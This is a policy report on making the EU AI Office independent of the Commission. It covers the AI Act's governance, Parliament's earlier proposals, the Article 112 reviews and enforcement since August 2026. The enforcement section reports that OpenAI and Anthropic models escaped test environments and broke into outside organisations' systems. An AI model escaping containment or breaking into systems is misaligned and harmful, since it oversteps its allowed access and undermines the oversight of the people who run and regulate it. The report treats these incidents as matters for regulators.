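# Making the EU AI Office an independent supervisor of general-purpose AI models

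## What the AI Office is and what independence would mean

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models in the European Union, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission set up the Office in early 2024, a few months before the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers under that law. Some politicians and researchers want a body outside the Commission to hold this power. They worry that the Commission, which also negotiates trade with foreign governments, will treat a company too leniently or too harshly for reasons unrelated to the law.

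### Models and systems

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from the products that use them. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while the ChatGPT application is a system. If a software firm buys access to GPT-5 and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider of a new AI system, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

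The rules for systems depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Other uses carry little more than transparency duties, or none. The rules for models depend on how capable the model is. Every GPAI provider has basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. By systemic risk, the Act means large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread through the many products using a model.

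The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expect such designations to end up in court, because a well-funded provider can use a legal challenge to delay the stricter duties. Designation is therefore a significant power, and whether a proposal would transfer it along with the other powers matters later in this report.

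Supervision follows the same split between models and systems. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power over GPAI providers and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which each member state must appoint, supervise most AI systems. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), these authorities check products already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A national authority would therefore examine a tool that ranks job applicants, while the AI Office would examine the model inside it.

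In July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved this line slightly. It gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the model. ChatGPT is one such system, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product. The amendment also gave the Office sole charge of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

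The lawmakers put models under the Commission to make the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at EU level, as Recital 162 of the Act explains. This is a good reason not to have 27 national authorities each test the same model, but a weaker one for choosing the Commission over another EU body, except to the extent that the synergies are with the Commission's other enforcement teams.

### The Commission and its Office

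The Commission is the EU's executive. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead it under a president, and its staff work in departments called directorates-general. The Commission proposes almost all EU laws, negotiates trade agreements for the EU, and enforces certain laws directly against companies. These include competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers the largest technology companies, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms.

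The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so the Commission is formally independent of the member states. The dispute over the AI Office is about the Commission's own politics. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, describes a Commission that began as a technocratic manager of the single market and now uses trade and defence policy to pursue geopolitical aims. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), by Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, an independent analyst, notes that when the EU hands enforcement to national authorities, it sometimes legally requires them to be independent, as it does for data protection. The Commission has no equivalent duty, although it writes the law, enforces it and evaluates how well it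 works.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate body. The AI Act defines it as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI and treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), under that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign contracts or appear in court in its own name. Novelli and colleagues point out that it also does not issue binding decisions of its own.

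Any decision the AI Office adopts under the 2026 amendment is legally a decision of the Commission, because lawmakers left the definition in Article 3 unchanged. The amendment's wording can misleadingly suggest that the Office is a regulator in its own right, since it repeatedly provides that the Office "may adopt a decision" or "shall adopt a decision". Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, call the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has wide practical tasks and some room to manoeuvre but no formal independence.

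The Office's tasks can conflict. Besides enforcement, the 2024 decision makes it responsible for supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and for contributing to the EU's competitiveness, so the same unit is supposed to promote the AI industry and police its largest suppliers.

### Three ways to organise an EU body

A Commission department, such as DG CONNECT, has no powers of its own but prepares and carries out the Commission's decisions. The Commission lists its powers over GPAI models in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict the model or take it off the market.

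An executive agency is a separate legal entity that the Commission itself creates, under a 2003 regulation, to run EU spending programmes. The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), for instance, manages grants. An executive agency can award or refuse a company money, but it cannot investigate or fine the company for breaking the law, and the regulation bars it from tasks that involve discretion in turning political choices into action. Zenner and Koomen want to turn HaDEA into an enforcer, which would mean making it a different kind of body.

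A decentralised agency is created by EU legislation, which the Parliament and the Council of member state governments normally adopt together. It has its own legal personality, board, budget and staff, and its founding law determines its powers over companies. The European Environment Agency collects and analyses information and cannot sanction anyone. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), by contrast, directly supervises credit rating agencies and can investigate and fine them. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), established in 2024, will directly supervise 40 financial groups. Campaigners who speak of an independent AI Office usually mean a body like ESMA or AMLA.

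Novelli and colleagues prefer a mixed arrangement, in which a Commission department keeps some of the AI work and one or more agencies do the rest at arm's length. They note that most decentralised agencies keep close ties to the department they regard as their "parent", so a new legal form may bring less independence than the founding law suggests.

### Five tests of independence

Independence here means freedom from instructions on individual cases. It is easier to compare bodies by asking five separate questions about each.

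1. Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them? A head whom politicians can remove at will has every reason to guess at their wishes. The usual safeguard is a fixed term with removal only for good cause. ESMA's leaders serve five years, renewable once, and lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The head of the AI Office is a Commission official, and neither the AI Act nor the 2024 decision gives that post any comparable protection.

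2. Who sets the budget? ESMA and AMLA charge fees to the firms they supervise, so nobody can punish them for an unwelcome case simply by cutting their grant. The AI Act requires no such fee from GPAI providers. The 2024 decision staffs the Office largely by redeploying people within DG CONNECT and pays for its operations from an EU spending programme. The 2026 amendment added a duty to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the yearly negotiation.

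3. Who signs the decision? The people who investigate a company may have no say over whether the case ends in a fine, or when. At AMLA an executive board, made up of the chair and five full-time independent members, decides on breaches and penalties. The AI Office investigates and helps to prepare decisions, and the Commission adopts them.

4. Who may give instructions? A government or parliament can reasonably set a regulator's general policy, and nobody in this debate wants to stop that. The test is whether anyone can tell it to drop, delay or soften a particular case. An agency's founding law can forbid its staff to seek or accept such instructions. The 2024 decision contains no such ban, and the Office's officials work in an ordinary departmental hierarchy.

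5. Who reviews the result? Companies can challenge decisions of the Commission, ESMA and AMLA before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can annul a decision and raise or lower a fine. A transfer would change little here. Court review also works mostly in one direction, since a company that receives a fine will appeal, while a case that the regulator never opened seldom reaches a judge.

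These questions are about formal independence, which is what the law provides. Actual independence shows in how a regulator responds when a powerful government or company objects to a case, and it is much harder to observe. As Bruegel points out, a regulator can distort enforcement by doing nothing, and outsiders can rarely prove that it should have acted.

The research that Bruegel reviews is mildly encouraging. Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries and found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Ma (2010) found that independence improved antitrust and merger enforcement, but that the effect vanished where governments kept political control of a formally independent authority. Both studies cover national competition authorities, and comparisons between countries with different laws are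 rough. Still, the findings suggest that good answers to the five questions help but are not enough.

### The proposal

The proposal would transfer the power to supervise, investigate and fine GPAI providers from the Commission to a body established by EU legislation that takes no instructions from the Commission on individual cases. This power already exists and covers the whole EU, so the proposal would mainly change who holds it. Model providers' duties would stay the same, national authorities would continue to check most AI systems, and the Commission would still propose any changes to the law.

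Versions of the idea differ on what else should move to the new body. It might take over the AI systems that the Office now supervises, or enforce the DSA and the DMA as well. Another choice is whether the Commission keeps the power of designation. In the agency that Bruegel designs for the DSA, the Commission could still decide which platforms fall under the stricter rules, and the agency would supervise them. The AI Act leaves the question of an agency open and requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether shortcomings in enforcement call for one.

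Supporters make two arguments:

- Political influence: a supervisor that has no part in trade talks or in bargaining with member states has less reason to spare a company, or to single one out, for political ends.
- Consistency: a specialised body with secure funding and leadership would apply the same rules in the same way from one company, and one year, to the next.

The consistency argument is often made about the 27 member states, whose authorities can interpret the same law differently. That is a real concern for AI systems, but the AI Act has already addressed it for GPAI models by giving the Commission sole enforcement power. The remaining, narrower claim is that the Commission's own enforcement will vary with political conditions, so the consistency argument depends heavily on the one about political influence.

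Opponents raise several objections:

- The Meroni doctrine, a line of case law that began in 1958, limits how much discretion the EU may delegate to an agency.
- The rules on AI are still changing, and a transfer would take expertise away from the officials who draft them.
- Separate bodies for AI, platforms and competition could find it harder to coordinate cases against the same company.
- A new agency costs money and takes years to build, and AMLA is expected to need about four.
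- Governments can fight over an agency's top appointments too, so the politics may simply move to a different place.

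## The European Parliament's proposals for an independent AI Office

The name "AI Office" comes from the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for an independent EU body of that name. Seven months later the Commission gave the name to part of its own digital department. Taking the Office out of the Commission would go much further than Parliament's plan, because Parliament's Office would have had no power to investigate or fine companies.

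### From an agency to an advisory board

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. In 2020 Parliament's legal affairs committee drafted another resolution, which asked the Commission to propose ethical rules for AI. According to the draft, Parliament "continues to call for the establishment of a European Agency" to keep the approach uniform across member states.

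Some members objected. The website Parltrack lists an amendment by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, to delete the sentence (*Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*), and one by Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal, to give the work to an existing European body instead (*134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*).

The committee then dropped the agency. Its final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), called for coordination by the Commission, other EU bodies, or both, and left the Commission to find a suitable structure. It named three examples of suitable bodies, which were the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA; the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data; and the European Ombudsman. The only new structure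 it suggested was a centre of expertise where academics and industry could exchange knowledge. Each member state would appoint a national authority to check compliance.

Parliament adopted the resolution in October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (European Parliament, 2020), describes the same loose coordination. The resolution is therefore weak evidence that Parliament wanted an AI agency in 2020, although the draft shows that some members did.

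The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints the proposal beside Parliament's later amendments. The Commission wanted a European Artificial Intelligence Board to advise and assist it, made up of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Commission would chair the Board, call its meetings and prepare its agenda, and the Board would need the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure. National authorities would investigate companies and fine them. The proposal contained no separate rules for GPAI models, so it did not address who should supervise their providers.

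### The Office that Parliament voted for

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act. In November 2022 they suggested replacing the Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, which draws on reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes this Office as slightly less than a full EU agency. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a case, the Office would have three months to issue a binding decision. Conservative MEPs had earlier resisted an agency because of the cost.

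DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, backed the idea. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* argues that AI systems are complex and change fast, so a central body of experts from the member states could guide and train national authorities. The association also hoped the body would help small firms find funding and understand the rules. It did not mention political pressure on the Commission, which would have had little enforcement work under the draft. The case for a separate body rested on expertise and on consistency between 27 national authorities.

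Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amended text made the AI Office "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality and its seat in Brussels. It required adequate money and staff but set no figures, and it did not provide for fees from companies.

The Office would have had three parts:

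- A management board would take the strategic decisions, adopt the budget, and appoint the executive director. Each member state's supervisory authority would have one vote. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, ENISA and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would each send a representative without a vote. The voting members would elect a chair for four years, renewable once.
- A secretariat under the executive director would do the daily work.
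- An advisory forum of companies, civil society, trade unions and academics would meet at least four times a year.

The text barred the executive director from seeking or taking instructions from any government or other body. Its safeguards against dismissal were weaker. The management board could shorten the director's term or remove the director, and unlike ESMA's rules, the text did not limit this to cases of serious misconduct.

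Parliament's idea of independence also differed from the current one. The Office would have been independent of the Commission, which would have had no vote on the board, but a recital provided that "Member States should provide the strategic direction and control". Parliament tried to limit governments' influence by making the national authorities independent too and banning them from taking instructions. Even so, a company with strong support from several governments might have been able to influence the Office through the board.

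### Coordination without enforcement powers

The text listed 19 tasks for the Office. It would advise the Commission and national authorities, mediate in their disputes, issue opinions on technical standards, support regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing new AI systems) and report each year on how the law was working.

Several of the Office's tasks concerned foundation models, Parliament's term for what the final Act calls GPAI models. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, the month the co-rapporteurs proposed an Office, and Parliament added duties for providers of such models over the following months. The Office would monitor the models and hold regular talks with their developers about compliance. It would also issue guidelines on how much training counts as a "large training run" and keep a record of known large training runs. Of the provisions in Parliament's text,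 these guidelines came closest to the power of designation that the Commission now holds.

Enforcement would have stayed with the member states. Suppose that a developer had released a foundation model across the EU without carrying out the risk assessment that Parliament's text required. The case would have gone as follows:

1. A national supervisory authority would investigate. Parliament extended the EU's general market surveillance rules to foundation models and gave national authorities the powers that come with them.
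2. The authority of the country where the infringement took place would lead the case, and the others would try to reach consensus with it. For a model that is available everywhere at once, this rule does not identify any one country.
3. If the infringement was widespread, or was likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one member state, the authority would inform the Office and could ask its counterparts to join a joint investigation. The Office would coordinate, but "Investigation powers shall remain within the competence of the national supervisory authorities".
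4. A national authority would impose any fine, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The Office would help to write guidelines on penalties and receive a yearly report of the fines.

If the authorities could not agree, the Office could only mediate. Its list of tasks no longer included making binding decisions on disputes, which Benifei and Tudorache had suggested in November 2022.

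Under one of Parliament's amendments, the Office "shall decide" whether a national authority's measure against an AI system is justified when the system complies with the law but still presents a serious risk. The next paragraph of the same article treats the decision as the Commission's, so this may have been a drafting slip. Either way, the amendment covered only measures that a national authority had already taken against a system, and did not let the Office open a case against a model provider.

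Parliament seems to have known how limited the Office was. The recital introducing it describes "advisory and coordination tasks" and adds that the EU should consider an AI agency if the Office proves insufficient for consistent application and effective cross-border enforcement.

In 2023, Parliament voted by a large majority for the Act as a whole, including a coordinating body that the Commission did not control. The vote is not evidence of majority support for an independent body that supervises AI companies directly, because the text did not include one.

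### How the Office came to sit inside the Commission

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the final text in closed negotiations that ended on 8 December 2023, so any explanation of why it left out the independent Office involves some inference.

Cost was one reason to hesitate over creating an independent agency, and DIGITAL SME mentions budgetary concerns even while arguing for one. But cost does not fully explain the hesitation, because an Office inside the Commission also needs staff, and one that supervises models directly needs more technical experts than the coordinating body in Parliament's text. A department is cheaper mainly at the start, because the Commission can move existing officials into it and does not have to pay for a separate administration.

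The Council was a second obstacle. Its negotiating position of December 2022 kept a board of member state representatives and contained no independent office. The final Act also kept the board, which advises the Commission and helps to coordinate national authorities. The Commission's AI Office provides the board's secretariat. Much of the coordinating work that Parliament had planned for one independent body therefore went to the board and a Commission department.

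The late arrival of rules on GPAI models was probably the main reason Parliament's Office was not adopted. Negotiators were still arguing over these rules in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct. Once lawmakers decided that the EU itself should supervise model providers, Parliament's Office was no longer suited to the job. They would have had to give it powers to investigate and fine, replace or bypass its board of 27 national authorities for decisions on individual cases, and make the arrangement comply with the Meroni doctrine. The Commission already had investigators, a procedure for fining companies, and experience with the DSA and competition law. Giving it the new task was the easy solution, and with weeks left it may have been the only one everyone could agree on.

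The European Commission adopted its decision establishing the Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political agreement. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed it. The decision took effect on 21 February as "a matter of urgency", more than five months before the AI Act entered into force. The stated reason was to start preparing for the Act as soon as possible. The independent Office that Parliament wanted would have had to wait for the Act, which would have created it.

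The decision gives the Office tasks well beyond coordination, including developing tests and benchmarks for GPAI models, watching for unforeseen risks, collecting complaints and investigating possible infringements. The Office must also ensure that supervision under the AI Act is "fully coordinated" with enforcement of the DSA and the DMA. One advantage of the arrangement is that this is easier within one department than between separate bodies.

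The final Act made supervision of model providers much stronger but less independent than it would have been under Parliament's text. It gave the task to one EU authority instead of 27 national ones and raised the maximum fine for a model provider from 2% to 3% of turnover, but the authority's staff answer to commissioners. The current proposal would combine direct EU supervision with independence, which neither Parliament's text nor the final Act did.

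The 2024 decision is also the Commission's own act, and its recitals allow the Commission to revise it once the AI Act is in place. The Commission could therefore add some safeguards without new legislation, such as a ban on giving the Office's staff instructions on individual cases. This ban would be weaker than one in a founding law, because a later Commission could remove it the same way.

### The reviews in Article 112

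Parliament did secure a promise to look at the question again. Its 2023 text required the Commission to evaluate the Office two years after the Act began to apply, and to assess after five years whether the EU needed an agency. Both duties survive in Article 112, almost word for word, and lawmakers added the agency question to the Commission's general review after three years. Counting from 2 August 2026, this gives three dates:

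| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works well, has sufficient powers and competences, and needs an upgrade or more resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The structure of enforcement and the possible need for a Union agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years, and again the need for an agency |

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 112* gives these dates. The copy published by Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, has the same deadlines for 2028 and 2029.

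Although the wording changed little, the first review is now very different. Parliament's text would have had the Commission examine an independent body and ask whether it needed stronger enforcement powers. Under the final Act, the Commission examines its own department. The 2024 decision also makes the Office responsible for conducting evaluations and preparing reports on the Act, so the Office will help write its own assessment unless the Commission gives the work to someone else.

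Article 112 also does not mention independence. The 2028 review covers the Office's functioning, powers, competences and resources. The later reviews cover an agency only as a way to fix "identified shortcomings". The Commission decides what counts as a shortcoming, and it is unlikely to include cases that it never opened for political reasons.

A critical finding in the Commission's reviews does not automatically lead to a new law. The Commission must add a proposal to its 2029 and 2031 reports only "where appropriate". Parliament can request a proposal, as it did in 2020, but cannot force the Commission to make one. Parliament has some influence over the reviews because the Commission must take its positions and findings into account and publish the 2029 report. If Parliament wants the reviews to assess the Office's independence, it would do well to say so before 2028 and to collect its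 own evidence on how the Office has handled individual cases.

### Renewed calls in 2026

In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Commission asked for the Office to have more powers over AI systems. Parliament could already have asked for more independence for the Office in return.

The European Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties set out their position in March in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In their amendments to the recitals, they wanted the Office to have adequate human, financial and technical resources, and enough staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies". They also wanted it to keep organised records of its communications with providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. Such records could help show whether a company had lobbied the Office over a case, but they would not cover pressure from a commissioner or a foreign government.

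None of these recitals on the Office's role provides for independence from the Commission. The committees did mention independence in an amendment about national bodies that protect fundamental rights, whose tasks and powers they wanted to safeguard. They accepted that the Commission would specify by implementing act the Office's market surveillance powers over these systems, including the power to fine. The final amendment kept the duty to provide resources.

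The committees had reasons not to raise the question of independence. The Commission had presented the amendment as a simplification, and the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 unless lawmakers postponed them in time. A dispute over a new agency could have delayed the whole amendment. The committees' silence suggests that few members saw independence as urgent, but it is weak evidence that Parliament opposes it.

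In April 2026, Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist who followed the amendment for his group, told a meeting of Parliament's constitutional affairs committee with national parliaments that the Office had about 140 people, that its work was visibly ineffective and that it was not under Parliament's direct control. He called for a specialised European AI agency to enforce the rules, coordinate better with member states and allow public oversight. In the 2024 European elections, his party, the Bulgarian Socialist Party, had promised to work for such an agency. He also wanted Parliament to set up its own AI observatory to give MEPs the expertise to scrutinise AI policy.

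In May Vigenin repeated the call in a plenary debate in Strasbourg on the security and regulation of AI. The Bulgarian news site Actualno covered the speech in *Българският евродепутат отново настоя за създаване на самостоятелна Европейска агенция за ИИ* ("Bulgarian MEP again calls for a separate European AI agency"). He warned that advanced AI could be used for cyberattacks, disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. He argued that the Office should become a full European agency, with the resources and expertise to monitor, evaluate and control the development of such systems.

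His complaint about results came early, since in April and May the Commission could not yet fine providers of GPAI models. Outsiders could hardly have told whether the Office was slow or timid, or was still waiting for its powers. The staff number is a better argument, but it mostly supports a larger budget. An independent agency with 140 people would face the same shortage, and some of them would have to do the personnel, finance and legal work that the Commission's central services now do.

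A new legal form could help with Vigenin's third complaint, the lack of direct parliamentary control, by making the Office more accountable. Under Parliament's 2023 text, the executive director would have had to attend hearings on the Office's activities and report to Parliament when invited. Today Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, who also answers for many other policies. But parliamentary control would not by itself make an agency independent, because MEPs also have companies in their constituencies and views on trade with the United States. The agency would need as much protection from their instructions on individual cases as from the Commission's.

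## The AI Office's supervision of models since August 2026

Between 2 August and early December 2026, the Commission used only its mildest formal power over GPAI providers, the request for information. The most sensitive requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Four months is too short a period to judge how the Office would treat a powerful company in a contested case, but long enough to see who takes which decisions and how many people do the work.

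### From a question to a fine

Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the Act set out the steps the Commission can take in supervising a model provider. It does not have to take all of them, and a provider that cooperates may face only the first request.

| Step | Article | Who acts, in the Act's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of providers | 88 and 89 | The AI Office, for the Commission |
| Alert about a risky model | 90 | The scientific panel, a group of outside experts |
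| Request for information | 91 | The Commission |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | The AI Office, after consulting the board of member states; the Commission requests access to the model |
| Request for measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | The Commission |
| Fine | 101 | The Commission |

Article 94 adds procedural rights for providers, such as the right to comment before the Commission acts against them.

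The Act mostly assigns preparatory work to the Office and decisions that bind a company to the Commission. This makes little legal difference, since the Office acts as the Commission. Who approves a decision within the Commission matters more. Commissioners can delegate routine measures to senior officials, but in competition cases they adopt fines together, and they will probably do the same under the AI Act. Officials would then run most of an investigation, but the commissioners, who are politicians, would decide its outcome.

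A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to the model through an API (the interface that software uses to query it) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

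Neither article gives officials a right to enter a lab. The 2026 amendment created a right to inspect premises, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises. The Office therefore depends largely on the information companies provide about their internal tests of models.

Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. This gives the Commission a lot of discretion. A commitment that sounds strict may require little of a company, and outsiders will rarely know what else the Commission considered.

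The Act calls even a recall a "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* reproduces the other grounds for fines, which include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information and refusing access to a model. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the limit only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

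Edwin Weijdema of the data backup company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

Few outsiders can start a case against a model provider. According to Help Net Security, the Office's public complaint tool does not cover the duties of GPAI providers. Employees and contractors can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Under Article 89(2), a company that builds on another provider's model can complain about that provider, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. The article also sets no deadline for a reply. The Commission is therefore largely free to choose its cases.

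### The first requests

The European Commission prefers to settle problems informally. It describes its technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while a law firm's article on the legal commentary site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

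According to Mondaq, the Office sent two sets of requests:

- One set concerned the security of models, their evaluation by external experts and the monitoring of models already on the market. Developers of some of the most advanced models received these questions.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. The Office asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law.

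Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This could mislead a recipient, because under the 2026 amendment a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 has no such exception for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested" and can be fined if it does not comply. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in November that all the leading companies had answered the safety questions.

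By then the Office was also dealing with the more difficult matter of AI models breaking into organisations' computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

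At first the Commission seemed to do nothing. On 30 July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted DIGITAL SME, the association that had backed Parliament's plan for an AI Office, as saying that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence". The next day Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official who left open whether a more formal follow-up was necessary. An independent agency would also keep such talks confidential, so it could look just as passive, though outsiders would have less reason to suspect a political motive.

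*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Office sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

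Virkkunen explained the new questions to Portuguese journalists. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

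In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

A case would be legally uncertain. The Act's definition of a GPAI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exempts internal testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could also object that the incidents they disclosed in July happened before the Commission could impose fines,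 although the duties had applied since August 2025.

An independent supervisor would face the same legal doubts and might also decide that the case was too weak. But if the Commission drops the case, it can cite the research exemption, and outsiders will not know whether it did so because of the law or because it was worried about the US reaction.

### What the scientific panel adds

Article 68 of the Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and they include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair.

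The panel gives the Office access to experts it would struggle to hire, because panel members can keep their jobs. It advises on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

The scientific panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office about a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, and at least a simple majority must support it, which means 31 members of a full panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request measures, and can lead it to designate the model as one with systemic risk. The Commission does not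 have to do any of this.

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider. One member, acting as rapporteur, must make the request with the support of a third of the panel. The Office can refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar members from working for a provider of AI models or systems during their term, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as a problem, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Office must publish the declarations. A past job at a provider does not disqualify an expert, and the rules do not restrict where members work after their term. This is a reasonable compromise, because a ban on former employees would exclude many people who know how the leading companies test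 their models.

The rules offer much less protection from the Commission. It appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and chooses members for particular tasks in consultation with the chair. The Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks the Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it.

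Panel members have more formal protection against dismissal than the head of the Office. The Commission may end their membership if they resign or break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not mention disagreement with the Commission as a ground.

Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the Office's lead scientific adviser in the summer, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel's published list still included him in November, so he advises the Office from within while belonging to a body that can issue alerts to it. The regulation does not forbid this, since it requires panel members to be independent of providers, not of the Commission.

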